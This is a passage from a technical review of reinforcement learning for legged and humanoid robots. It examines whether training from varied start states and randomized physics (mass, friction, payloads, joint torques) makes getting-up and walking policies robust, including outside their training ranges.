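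### Humanoids that get up

Eight years later, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*. They used a method they call HumanUP to train the Unitree G1 to stand up after a fall. They generated 20,000 face-up and 20,000 face-down starting poses by randomizing the joint angles of a simulated robot, dropping it from half a metre and letting it settle for ten seconds. They trained on half of each set and tested on the other half. They also trained a comparison policy from a single lying pose, keeping the rest of the method unchanged.

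Two other groups made less controlled comparisons, and their results support the same conclusion. *ReLoco* (2026) tests controllers on the Tiangong 3.0, a 1.70 m, 64.5 kg humanoid. A controller trained to copy a single get-up sequence succeeded every time from the first pose of that sequence, but only about half the time from random fallen poses.

Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, trained the G1 to jump onto a box, climb onto it and climb down. Each policy practised both imitating a recorded motion from starts close to the recording and reaching a random goal from a much wider range of starts. The team also trained policies without the goal-reaching task, and tested both versions with the robot displaced by up to 2 metres and turned by up to 45 degrees (less for climbing down).

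The table shows success rates from varied starts.

| Test | Narrow training starts | Wide training starts | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up, face up (He and colleagues) | 65.4% | 95.3% | nothing |
| Rolling from front to back (He and colleagues) | 37.3% | 94.4% | nothing |
| Getting up, face down (He and colleagues) | 30.3% | 92.1% | nothing |
| Getting up (*ReLoco*) | 49.7% | 98.3% | the whole method |
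| Walking and jumping onto a box (Wang and colleagues) | 27% | 62% | goals and rewards |
| Walking and climbing onto a box (Wang and colleagues) | 53% | 76% | goals and rewards |
| Climbing down (Wang and colleagues) | 70% | 98% | goals and rewards |

The HumanUP policy trained on one pose has a robustness gap of 30 to 62 percentage points when the policy trained on varied poses is the specialist. The gap is largest from face-down poses because the robot must roll over before getting up, so failures compound. The single-pose policy's success rates on these two steps, 37.3% and 65.4%, multiply to 24%, not far below the 30% it achieved on both together.

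These results show that varied starts help a great deal with getting up, at least when the test poses are generated the same way as the training poses. On the physical robot, the full method also did better than the version trained on one pose. Across six kinds of ground, including a snow field and a grassy slope, it got the robot up from its back in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's controller.

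Wang and colleagues also found that a policy can fail when it follows its recording too closely. They tested a tracking controller that receives the recorded motion as an input. It jumped onto the box in 98% of trials from normal starts but only 17% from displaced ones. When the robot started too close to the box, the controller often made it jump backwards to match the recording again.

A similar effect appears when robots learn from examples instead of by trial and error. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) generates training examples for humanoids that walk and handle objects. Starting the robot in the same pose in every example cut the average success rate from 89% to 51%.

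### From easy starts to hard ones

Simply adding hard starts can fail, because an untrained policy may never reach a reward from them. If getting up takes ten correct movements in a row and an untrained policy makes each one half the time, it will get up from the ground once in 1,024 attempts on average. From halfway up, it will succeed once in 32 attempts, and from just before the last movement, once in two. A curriculum therefore includes many easy starts early in training and shifts towards hard ones later.

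Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, took starting poses from recordings of people getting up and sorted them by height and uprightness. A quarter of the lying poses were instead randomized poses on the back, front and sides. The first stage of training started 20% of episodes lying down, 40% partway up and 40% nearly standing. The second stage changed the shares to 40%, 40% and 20%. The easier starts let the policy practise shifting its weight onto its feet before it could reliably reach those poses from the floor.

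The final policy got up from the ground in all 1,024 simulated tests without obstacles. On the same starts, HumanUP succeeded in 97.6% of tests and HoST, the method from *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025), in 98.7%. Lu and colleagues did not train a version without the easier starts, so the result doesn't show how much the curriculum mattered.

He and colleagues used a different order in HumanUP, which first finds a fast get-up motion from one lying pose, with some standing starts mixed in. It then slows the motion eightfold and trains a second policy to follow it from varied poses, while limiting jerky movement and torque. Combining all of this in one stage failed completely. They attribute the failure to the strict limits on movement, not the varied poses, so the result supports training in stages but not necessarily a curriculum of start states.

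Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that wide starts can be introduced too early. Their curriculum begins mostly with imitation from narrow starts and gradually adds the task with wide starts and random goals. When they mixed both tasks fully from the beginning, the robot never learned to jump or climb onto the box, even from normal starts, although it learned to walk and climbed down in 96% of trials. The random goals may have caused the failure as much as the wide starts.

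Another option is to keep the wide range of start states but make them physically easier. During training, *ReLoco* applies an upward force to the head of a fallen robot. In the best setting, the force began at 400 newtons, about 63% of the robot's weight. Once the robot got up in more than 80% of attempts, each reset from a fallen pose lowered the force by 20 newtons until it reached zero.

| Initial force | Progress | Final success without help |
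|---|---|---|
| 0 N | first passed 80% success near iteration 16,900 | 91.5% |
| 400 N | force reached zero near iteration 1,900 | 95.5% |
| 600 N | force reached zero near iteration 3,700 | 92.0% |

The speed-up is large. The differences in final success are small, and each row comes from a single training run, so they may be due to chance.

### Resets to a recorded motion

When a policy imitates a recording, the recording supplies useful start states. DeepMimic starts each episode at a random point in the recording and gives the body the pose and speed recorded there. Peng and colleagues call this reference state initialization.

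The paper uses a backflip as an example. A policy that always starts on its feet must learn to jump properly before it can discover that rotating in mid-air earns a high reward. Until it can land, jumping lowers its score. A policy that sometimes starts upside down in mid-air gets the reward for rotating immediately and can practise the landing separately.

The table shows average returns as a share of the maximum. All tests began from one fixed pose and ran to the end.

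| Motion | Varied starts, with termination | Fixed start, with termination | Varied starts, no termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

The returns understate the benefit for the backflip. Without varied starts, the character never learned to flip and made a small backward hop instead, which still scored 0.730. For walking and the spin kick, varied starts made no real difference. The table shows that varied starts help with learning difficult motions. It does not show whether they make a policy robust, because every test began from the same pose.

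The last column seems to contradict Rajeswaran and colleagues, whose policies became more robust without termination. The results probably differ because of what the robot was rewarded for after a fall. Rajeswaran and colleagues rewarded a fallen walker for raising its torso. In DeepMimic, a fallen character could collect some reward by acting out the motion while lying down, and termination removed that option. Peng and colleagues add that without termination, the character spends most of early training struggling on the floor. Termination also has a drawback, according to Rajeswaran and colleagues, because two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if only one crosses the termination threshold.

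*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) combines the two approaches to train a G1 to learn martial arts from video. Some episodes start from a frame of the video, and the rest start from a fallen pose, made by switching off the simulated motors and letting the robot drop. During normal tracking, a large error ends the episode immediately, but if the robot's shoulders are far from the correct height, it gets three seconds to recover before the episode can end.

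Resets to a recording can also go wrong. A pose copied from video may be impossible for the robot, especially in mid-jump. *KungfuAthleteBot* therefore favours slow frames. It adds up the squared velocities of the joints and body parts in frame *t* to get an energy *E_t*, and starts from that frame with probability

$$p_t=\frac{e^{-E'_t}}{\sum_j e^{-E'_j}},\qquad E'_t=\max(E_t,E_0)$$

where *E*₀ is the energy of the first frame. A frame with two more units of energy is about seven times less likely to be chosen. The maximum keeps nearly motionless frames from dominating. On a backflip, this reached usable tracking much earlier than a method that restarts wherever the policy makes the largest errors, because the largest errors came from mid-air poses that the robot could not reproduce.

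Self-Trajectory Augmentation did well with hard starts, but the robot had already reached those states in its own runs and continued from them. Choosing hard starts appears to work only if recovery from them is possible.

*ConTrack* (2026) deals with the same problem in simulated hands that manipulate objects. Copying a recorded hand pose can put fingers and object into contacts that the simulator can't produce and leave no way to recover. ConTrack instead keeps a library of simulator states for each moment of the motion and refreshes it during training.

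Even with realistic resets, if every episode starts exactly on the recorded motion, a policy may never have to deal with the errors that build up over a long run from the beginning. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) therefore trains first with resets along the whole motion and then only from the first frame. The second stage narrows the range of start states, but it makes the policy reach later states through its own movements, as it will in use.

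### What wide starts cost

A policy trained on wide starts may walk just as well as before even if its average return is lower, because it can spend part of an episode getting up. Suppose a walker earns 3 points per step while walking and nothing while getting up, which takes 200 of an episode's 1,000 steps. It scores 3,000 from upright starts and 2,400 from the ground. If half of the episodes start on the ground, the average is 2,700, which is 10% lower even though the gait is the same. To measure any loss in performance from training on wide starts, researchers need to test the policies trained with and without them from the original starts.

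When Wang and colleagues added the task with wide starts, success from normal starts rose from 99% to 100% for jumping, from 97% to 100% for climbing up and from 91% to 100% for climbing down. The added training could still have reduced speed or efficiency, which success rates don't measure. In *ReLoco*'s tests from the recorded starting pose, the policy trained on varied starts got up faster than the controller that copied one sequence (2.3 seconds against 3.8), but it used about a third more mechanical work.

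Learning also takes longer, as Reda and colleagues found with a wider range of starting joint angles. This is partly because the policy must also learn to get up, and episodes spent on that leave fewer for practising walking. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained policies only to recover from heavily randomized starts, and used 5 million simulator steps on HalfCheetah and 3 million on Ant. That is three to five times what Raffin and colleagues gave each algorithm to learn to run, though neither budget is necessarily the minimum.

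Training a policy on two skills can also make it worse at each. *ReLoco* rewards a policy for moving like recorded people, using a second network trained to distinguish the policy's movements from the recordings. The table compares several versions of that reward, each tested in one training run with the same number of iterations.

| Reward for human-like motion | Error in walking speed | Success at getting up |
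|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 m/s | 0% |
| One judge for all motions | 0.86 m/s | 94.6% |
| One judge that is told whether the robot is upright | 0.15 m/s | 90.2% |
| Separate outputs for upright and fallen robots | 0.13 m/s | 96.8% |

The policy that never learned to get up follows speed commands best, so there may be a real trade-off. But most of the performance drop in the second row disappears when training separates the two skills, which suggests that much of the drop comes from how the skills are combined. *StableMimic* (2026) separates them inside the policy, with one set of parameters for following a motion and another for recovery, and blends their commands according to what the robot senses. The robot got up in all 100 trials in which a push had knocked it over.

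### Starts that practice alone does not solve

Training from a wide range of start states doesn't guarantee recovery, even from states within that range. SafeExplorer's recovery policy for Ant remained unreliable on the randomized starts it had trained on. The states a designer samples can also differ from those a learning robot actually falls into. For example, the Ant robot always started recovery training face up, but in use it could land face down. On Walker2d, a recovery policy's performance when tested from real failures predicted how useful it would be, but its training return did not.

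Changing the surroundings can also show the limits of training from a wider range of start states. *UniReLo* (2026) trains a humanoid to get up and then walk. Averaged over starts on the front, back and side, it succeeded in 98.0% of trials on flat ground and 89.2% on a 15-degree slope. When Lu and colleagues covered the fallen robot with a plate that could only be lifted, HoST's success fell from 98.7% to 59.8% and HumanUP's from 97.6% to 34.4%, although both had trained from many fallen poses.

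Lu and colleagues trained their own policy under such plates, and it succeeded in 88.5% of trials. Starting under a plate was not enough by itself, because success fell to 18.9% when they removed the reward for making room between the robot and the plate. That was well below HoST's rate, even though HoST had never been trained under a plate. Without that reward, the policy still started in the right states but rarely found the sideways escape that would have earned it a reward.

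## Does training on varied physics carry over to physics outside the range?

Training on a wider range of start states mostly helps a policy with starts like the ones it has practised, and the same may be true of physical constants such as mass and friction. Nobody can train on every value a robot might encounter, so a policy may have to extrapolate (work outside the training range) as well as interpolate (work inside it).

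For the pendulum, the limit of extrapolation can be calculated exactly. The best worst-case policy for masses from 1 kg to *M* kg is the specialist for *M*, whose weight on the angle is 2*Mgl*. It can hold up a pendulum of mass *m* as long as 2*Mgl* exceeds *mgl*, so *m* must be below 2*M*. A policy prepared for masses up to 2.5 kg therefore also brings a 4 kg pendulum back from a small lean, but lets a 5.5 kg pendulum fall. There is no such formula for walking robots, so researchers have to find the limit by testing.

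### Six tasks in three versions

By 2018, several groups had tested policies on changed physics, each with its own tasks and its own changes. Packer and colleagues built a common test from four classic control problems and two locomotion tasks, Roboschool's Hopper and HalfCheetah. The classic problems are balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm and holding a pendulum upright. Each task has three versions:

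- **Deterministic:** every physical constant stays at its default.
- **Random:** each episode draws every constant from an interval around the default.
- **Extreme:** each episode draws every constant from two intervals on either side of the random one.

The table gives the ranges for the two locomotion tasks.

| Constant | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power, Hopper | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
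| Motor power, HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density, both | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction, both | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

In the extreme version, all three constants lie outside the random range at once, so a hopper can have weak motors, a heavy torso and low friction in the same episode. The test is demanding, but it can't show which constant makes a policy fail.

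The six algorithms are PPO, A2C and two variants of each. Unlike TD3 and SAC, A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns only from fresh episodes. One variant adds EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes. The other adds RL², which feeds recent states, actions and rewards to a network with memory so that it can adapt to the current physics. Packer and colleagues trained every policy for 15,000 episodes, tuned the settings separately for each training version, and repeated the whole search five times.

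### The three scores

Every score is a percentage of successful episodes, and success on Hopper and HalfCheetah means walking 20 metres. The default score comes from training and testing on the deterministic version, and the interpolation score from training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score combines three success rates in a geometric mean:

$$\text{extrapolation}=\left(s_{D\to R}\times s_{D\to E}\times s_{R\to E}\right)^{1/3}$$

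Here *s*_{D→R} is the success rate of a policy trained on the deterministic version and tested on the random one, and the other rates are labelled the same way. The paper gives only the combined score, so the rates in this example are invented. If they were 60%, 20% and 40%, their product would be 48,000 and the score would be its cube root, 36.3, a little below the ordinary average of 40. If any rate were zero, the score would be zero too.

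Only *s*_{R→E} measures whether training on varied physics carries over to physics outside the range. The other two rates describe policies that trained on fixed physics. In the example, doubling *s*_{R→E} from 40% to 80% would raise the score only from 36.3 to 45.8.

Packer and colleagues also trained policies on the extreme version. These policies are the specialists for that version, but none of the three scores uses them. A low extrapolation score may therefore be partly due to robots that are hard for any policy to control.

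### Do ordinary algorithms generalize better?

Each cell of the next table gives the default, interpolation and extrapolation scores, in that order. PPO, A2C and their EPOpt variants used networks without memory.

| Algorithm | Average of six tasks | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78 / 71 / 48 | 97 / 95 / 39 | 86 / 40 / 10 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85 / 85 / 59 | 100 / 99 / 53 | 59 / 81 / 21 |
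| A2C | 78 / 77 / 64 | 85 / 92 / 41 | 15 / 11 / 2 |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RL²-A2C | 46 / 46 / 34 | 88 / 62 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RL²-PPO | 22 / 30 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO handles varied physics almost perfectly inside the training range, but its score drops by more than half outside it. On Hopper, PPO loses more than half of its default score even inside the range.

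The paper mainly concludes that ordinary algorithms generalize better than algorithms designed to generalize, and three of the four specialized algorithms do have the lowest averages in the table. But those three often failed to learn even the default tasks, and low scores after failed training are not evidence of poor extrapolation.

EPOpt-PPO did learn, and it beat PPO in extrapolation by 15 points on HalfCheetah and 11 on Hopper. Packer and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest that EPOpt needs continuous commands to work. With five runs each, both differences have a standard error of about 8 points, so the evidence for better extrapolation is moderate. The evidence is stronger for EPOpt's interpolation gain on Hopper, from 40% to 81%. EPOpt's default score on Hopper has a spread of 48 points, which suggests that about two of the five runs never learned to hop on fixed physics.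 Such runs would score zero for extrapolation no matter how well training on varied physics went.

The six-task averages also depend heavily on the pendulum task. PPO never learned to hold the pendulum upright on fixed physics, so its extrapolation score there is zero. Without that task, EPOpt's average gain over PPO shrinks from 11 points to 2, and A2C's lead over PPO from 15 points to less than one.

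The benchmark provides limited evidence about running robots. The size of the drop depends partly on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that a policy trained on the defaults would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Also, only two of the six tasks involve locomotion. On the hill-climbing task, PPO scored higher in extrapolation (90%) than in interpolation (84%), probably because many of the extreme cars were light and had strong engines.

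### Domain randomization on real robots

People who train legged robots in simulation now routinely use domain randomization, which means drawing the physics parameters from a range, usually afresh in each episode. Training maximizes the average return over the range, as EPOpt does when *ε* = 1.

The ranges usually reflect what the robot will carry and how well its engineers know its parts. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the added mass from −1 to 5 kg because its wheeled and legged robot would carry navigation equipment. *JEPLO* (2026) lists −2 to 5 kg for a walking robot, with friction from 0 to 2.0 and a random push every four seconds. *HuMBLE* (2026) also varied joint friction for the humanoid Atlas R1 because the ankle mechanism tends to stick.

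Ranges like these include as many real conditions as possible, so that the policy can interpolate between physics it saw in training. However, a robot may still encounter a load outside the range, and a wide range also causes problems for a policy that can't tell which physics apply.

### Cautious and adaptive policies

A policy that reacts only to the current sensor readings must give the same response to a light robot and a heavy one in the same pose, so it has to use a compromise, such as a low, careful gait. An adaptive policy also uses the recent past, because how the robot responded to earlier commands contains information about its mass and friction.

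The pendulum shows how this can work. Rearranging its equation of motion for a 1 m rod gives

$$m=\frac{u}{\ddot\theta-g\theta}$$

Suppose the pendulum leans at 0.05 rad and the motor applies 0.98 Nm towards upright, so that *u* = −0.98. If the lean then accelerates outward at 0.0985 rad/s², the mass must be −0.98/(0.0985 − 0.4905) = 2.5 kg, and the policy can switch to the weights for 2.5 kg. On a 1 kg pendulum, the same calculation would give the lower mass, and the policy would avoid the extra effort that a cautious policy uses.

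Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a widely used method from 2021, learns a similar estimate for robots with no simple formula:

1. In simulation, one network reads the true physical constants and compresses them into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input.
2. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the robot's recent readings and commands.
3. On the robot, where the true constants are unknown, the policy uses the second network's prediction.

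The pendulum formula works for any mass, but a network is trained only on masses within a certain range. An adaptive policy may therefore interpolate well within that range and still estimate a load outside it incorrectly.

### Payloads

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared the two kinds of policy on a two-legged, point-footed robot weighing about 19 kg. In their simulator-to-simulator test, policies trained in one physics engine and then ran in another, which imitates some of the mismatch between simulation and reality without risking a robot. The target robot carried 15 kg or walked on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

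The narrow training range covered added masses of −1 to 3 kg and friction of 0.4 to 1.2, so both targets lay outside it. The wide range, −1 to 20 kg and 0.05 to 1.5, included both. Each trained policy followed 100 speed commands of 10 seconds each, and the table shows averages over three training runs.

| Training | Success, 15 kg load | Speed error, 15 kg load | Success, friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
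| Narrow range | 3% | 1.29 m/s | 54% |
| Wide range | 0% | not given | 0% |
| Wide range with RMA | 70% | 0.44 m/s | 95% |
| Estimated target physics | 96% | 0.32 m/s | 0% |
| Learned model of the target | 97% | 0.24 m/s | 99% |

The policy trained on estimated target physics is a usable specialist for the heavy load but not for the slippery floor, because the estimation procedure put the floor's friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25. The narrow policy has a robustness gap of 93 percentage points when compared with this specialist on the heavy load.

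The wide-range policy scored zeros in the second row even though it stayed up. It crouched so low that it walked on its knees, an extreme case of a cautious policy, and Dai and colleagues counted this as a failure because the task required upright walking. RMA, trained on the same range, mostly walked upright, although its success with the load varied by 26 points between runs. Both targets lie inside the wide range, so RMA's scores show interpolation, not extrapolation.

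The last row shows Dai and colleagues' own method, which needs data from the target conditions. They collected about 30 minutes of motion under those conditions with 20 different policies, used it to adjust a learned model of the robot's physics, and continued training the narrow policy inside that model. On the physical robot, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet.

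Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, tested adaptive policies with loads well beyond those used in training. Every policy was trained on flat ground with −1 to 3 kg added to a four-legged robot whose trunk weighs 5.6 kg. The tests added up to 11.2 kg, roughly the weight of the whole robot. A trial succeeded if the robot covered 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling. The table averages results over flat ground and four kinds of terrain absent from training.

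| Policy | 8.4 kg added | 11.2 kg added | Average over all loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without adaptation | 1.0% | 0.0% | 47.2% |
| RL2AC | 44.9% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| RMA | 84.6% | 36.4% | 81.7% |
| CARO | 87.4% | 64.5% | 87.1% |

RL2AC combines a learned estimate of the surroundings with an adaptive torque controller. CARO gives the policy a signal calculated from a simplified model in which the robot's trunk is fixed in place:

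$$r=M_f(q)\,\ddot q+h_f(q,\dot q)-\tau_{\text{cmd}}$$

The first two terms are the joint torques that the observed motion would require under the fixed-trunk model, and *τ*_cmd is the torque the controller commanded. A heavier load changes how the legs must push, so it changes *r*. The robot doesn't measure joint acceleration directly, so CARO uses a running estimate of *r* that lags changes by about half a second.

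All four policies trained on the same varied physics, so randomization alone can't explain why their scores differ. With 8.4 kg, nearly three times the largest trained load, the policy without adaptation almost always failed, while RMA succeeded in 85% of trials. Adaptation can therefore work far outside the trained range. At 11.2 kg, RMA's success rate dropped to 36%, even though CARO shows that at least 64.5% is achievable.

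The comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues tested one trained policy per method and wrote their own versions of the rival methods. RMA beat CARO on rough slopes, 74% to 65%. The physical robot failed with 6.5 kg on its back when it used the policy without adaptation, but still walked forward with 8.5 kg when it used CARO.

How far a policy extrapolates also depends on the robot and the test. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, trained a different four-legged robot with payloads of −1 to 2 kg. On slopes, every version of their policy succeeded in every trial with payloads of up to 9 kg. However, those trials lasted only 200 control steps, so they may have ended before slower failures appeared.

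### Damaged legs

An adaptive policy may not cope with a new kind of change. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, trained a six-legged robot with one of three joint motors sometimes switched off, then tested it with other motors switched off. At the commanded speed, the robot would cover 15 metres in 20 seconds. With the lower joint of the front left leg disabled, RMA, an adaptive policy, covered 1.8 metres on average. Guo and Gao's network covered 14.3 metres. It processes every leg with the same weights, so experience with one leg can help another. RMA covered over 13 metres when some joints of the middle legs were disabled.

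Unlike a heavy load, a disabled joint changes which legs can push, not just how hard they must push. RMA can adapt only if its training included conditions that call for a similar response.

### Random torques instead of random constants

A simulator can only vary the constants it contains. If its joints are rigid, for example, no choice of mass or friction will make them springy. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by adding random torques that depend on the robot's state.

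They start from the idea that a changed constant has the same effect as an extra force, as with the heavier hopper torso earlier. For any motion of a robot with changed constants,

$$\tau_{\text{needed}}=\tau_{\text{input}}+\tau_{\text{extra}}(s)$$

Here *τ*_needed is the joint torque that the same motion would take under the nominal physics, and *τ*_input is the torque from the motors. The changed constants cause the difference, *τ*_extra, which depends on the state *s*. Domain randomization produces only the extra torques that some setting of the simulator's constants can cause. Cha and colleagues instead generate extra torques with a small neural network, up to 50 Nm per joint, along with forces of up to 80 N on the robot's base. The network is not trained. Its weights are drawn at random for each episode, so each episode has a different pattern of disturbances. Half of the simulated robots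 get no disturbance, which helps the policy learn a proper gait.

Cha and colleagues trained policies for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, and ran 2,048 simulated trials per condition. The first condition used the randomization ranges from training, and the second widened them by 10%. "Random force injection", an earlier method, adds random forces that do not depend on the robot's state.

| Training | Success, original ranges | Success, wider ranges |
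|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| State-dependent random torques | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The new method loses 1.3 points outside the range, compared with 4.6 for domain randomization. However, it already leads by 5.6 points inside the range, which accounts for most of its 8.9-point lead outside. This is a modest test of extrapolation, since the ranges grew by only a tenth. It's also unclear how much the friction range changed, because the paper gives two different test ranges for it.

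Cha and colleagues' tests with effects missing from the simulator are more informative. When they put springs in the joints and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second, the policy trained with state-dependent torques averaged 0.36 metres per second, and the one trained with domain randomization didn't move forward at all. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all three policies trained with state-dependent torques stayed upright for the full minute, while all three domain-randomized policies fell within six seconds.

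The domain-randomized policy was a weak baseline in the spring test, averaging only 0.42 metres per second even without springs. But tests on the real robot gave a similar result. Fitted with heavier feet and extra batteries, the robot fell on a thick gym mat under every domain-randomized policy and crossed it under every policy trained on state-dependent torques. All the methods worked on an ordinary laboratory floor.

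### A slippery floor

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, used a physical four-legged robot to isolate the effect of varying friction during training. They trained two policies with varied masses, lengths and centres of mass. Friction varied between 0.6 and 1.0 for one policy and stayed at 1.0 for the other. The robot then followed the same commands ten times with each policy on a wet vinyl sheet.

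The robot fell in three of ten trials with the policy trained without friction randomization and in none of ten with the policy trained with it. All the falls happened while it was walking forward. When walking backward, it slipped with both policies, and they differed only slightly after that. On carpet, the two policies were nearly indistinguishable.

Naik and colleagues conclude that friction randomization made walking more stable, but their result is only weak evidence for this. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would be by the policy trained without friction randomization about one time in ten. The paper also doesn't report a friction coefficient for the wet vinyl, so it is unclear whether the test was inside or outside the training range.

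The policies differed more clearly on a side slope. A policy trained on flat ground without randomization walked well on a flat surface in a laboratory that imitates the Moon, but fell in nine of ten trials across the slope. The policy trained with varied friction and body constants, also on flat ground, sometimes made it across, so training on one kind of variation again gave some protection against another.

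### Can a robot do without randomization?

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, called randomization "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. They trained a policy for the four-legged robot Laikago in simulation with fixed physics, and the real robot walked without further training. An earlier group had needed both randomization and further adaptation on the real robot to get a Laikago to trot and pace.

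The team traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were soft, with a gain of 40 instead of the earlier group's 220. When a foot lands slightly early, a soft joint gives way, while a stiff one pushes hard against the ground to reach its target angle.

They then removed the velocity estimate from a pacing policy and stiffened the joints for a trotting policy, and trained each altered design with and without randomization. The table shows the largest disturbances the policies withstood in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

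| Policy | Added mass | Control delay | Sideways push | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | walked |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
| The same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |
| Trotting, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | walked |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failed |
| The same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failed |

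Randomization didn't fix either design. It even lowered the average load the policies could carry, although mass was one of the randomized constants. (The drop is uncertain for the stiff joints, because the 18 kg figure has a spread of 12 kg.) The exception was delay, a constant that mattered and on which the policies clearly extrapolated. Training included delays of up to 20 ms, and the randomized policies tolerated about twice that. When Xie and colleagues randomized delay alone in the original design, the limit rose from 17 to 32 ms both in simulation and on the robot.

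The experiment supports Xie and colleagues' advice to randomize only the constants that cause trouble. It is weaker evidence that randomization is useless for a well-designed policy, because the table includes randomized versions of only the two altered designs. They tested gentle gaits and expect the mismatch with reality to be larger for running and jumping.

### The cost of a wider range

When Xie and colleagues randomized the original trotting design, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Packer and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in HalfCheetah. Under policies trained on the random and extreme versions of the environment, it leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, but it could recover after landing on its face.

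Xiao and colleagues report that return at the end of training was lower when the randomization was wider. They attribute this to the fact that a policy that can't sense the physics has to move in a way that works under many possible conditions, for example by keeping the body low. But as with wider start states, the return may be lower only because training included harder cases. A fair comparison tests the policies on the same nominal physics, as Xie and colleagues did in their speed test.

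Cha and colleagues compared three sets of training ranges for TOCABI. Link mass varied from 0.8 to 1.2 times the default in the narrow set, 0.6 to 1.4 in the medium set, and 0.4 to 1.6 in the wide set. The error in forward speed fell from 0.35 metres per second with the narrow set to 0.20 with the medium set, then rose to 0.27 with the wide set. A likely reason for the narrow set's larger error is that the policies were trained in one simulator and tested in another, so even the "nominal" test involved slightly unfamiliar physics, for which the narrow set may not have prepared them.

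Giving a policy more information can reduce the performance lost to training on a wide range of physics. In Dai and colleagues' payload test, RMA kept the wide range and avoided the crawl, but it still used 134 watts, compared with 88 for the policy adjusted to the target. Xiao and colleagues first train a policy on fixed physics, along with a model that predicts the robot's next sensor readings. They then train a second policy on varied physics, with the first policy's command and the predicted readings as extra inputs that indicate how an ideal gait would continue. On rough slopes, adding these inputs cut the squared speed error from 0.39 to 0.16. The inputs also helped outside the trained range. Training included pushes of up to 1 metre per second, and in 2,000 tests with pushes of up to 3, the robot stayed up over 300 more times with the extra inputs.
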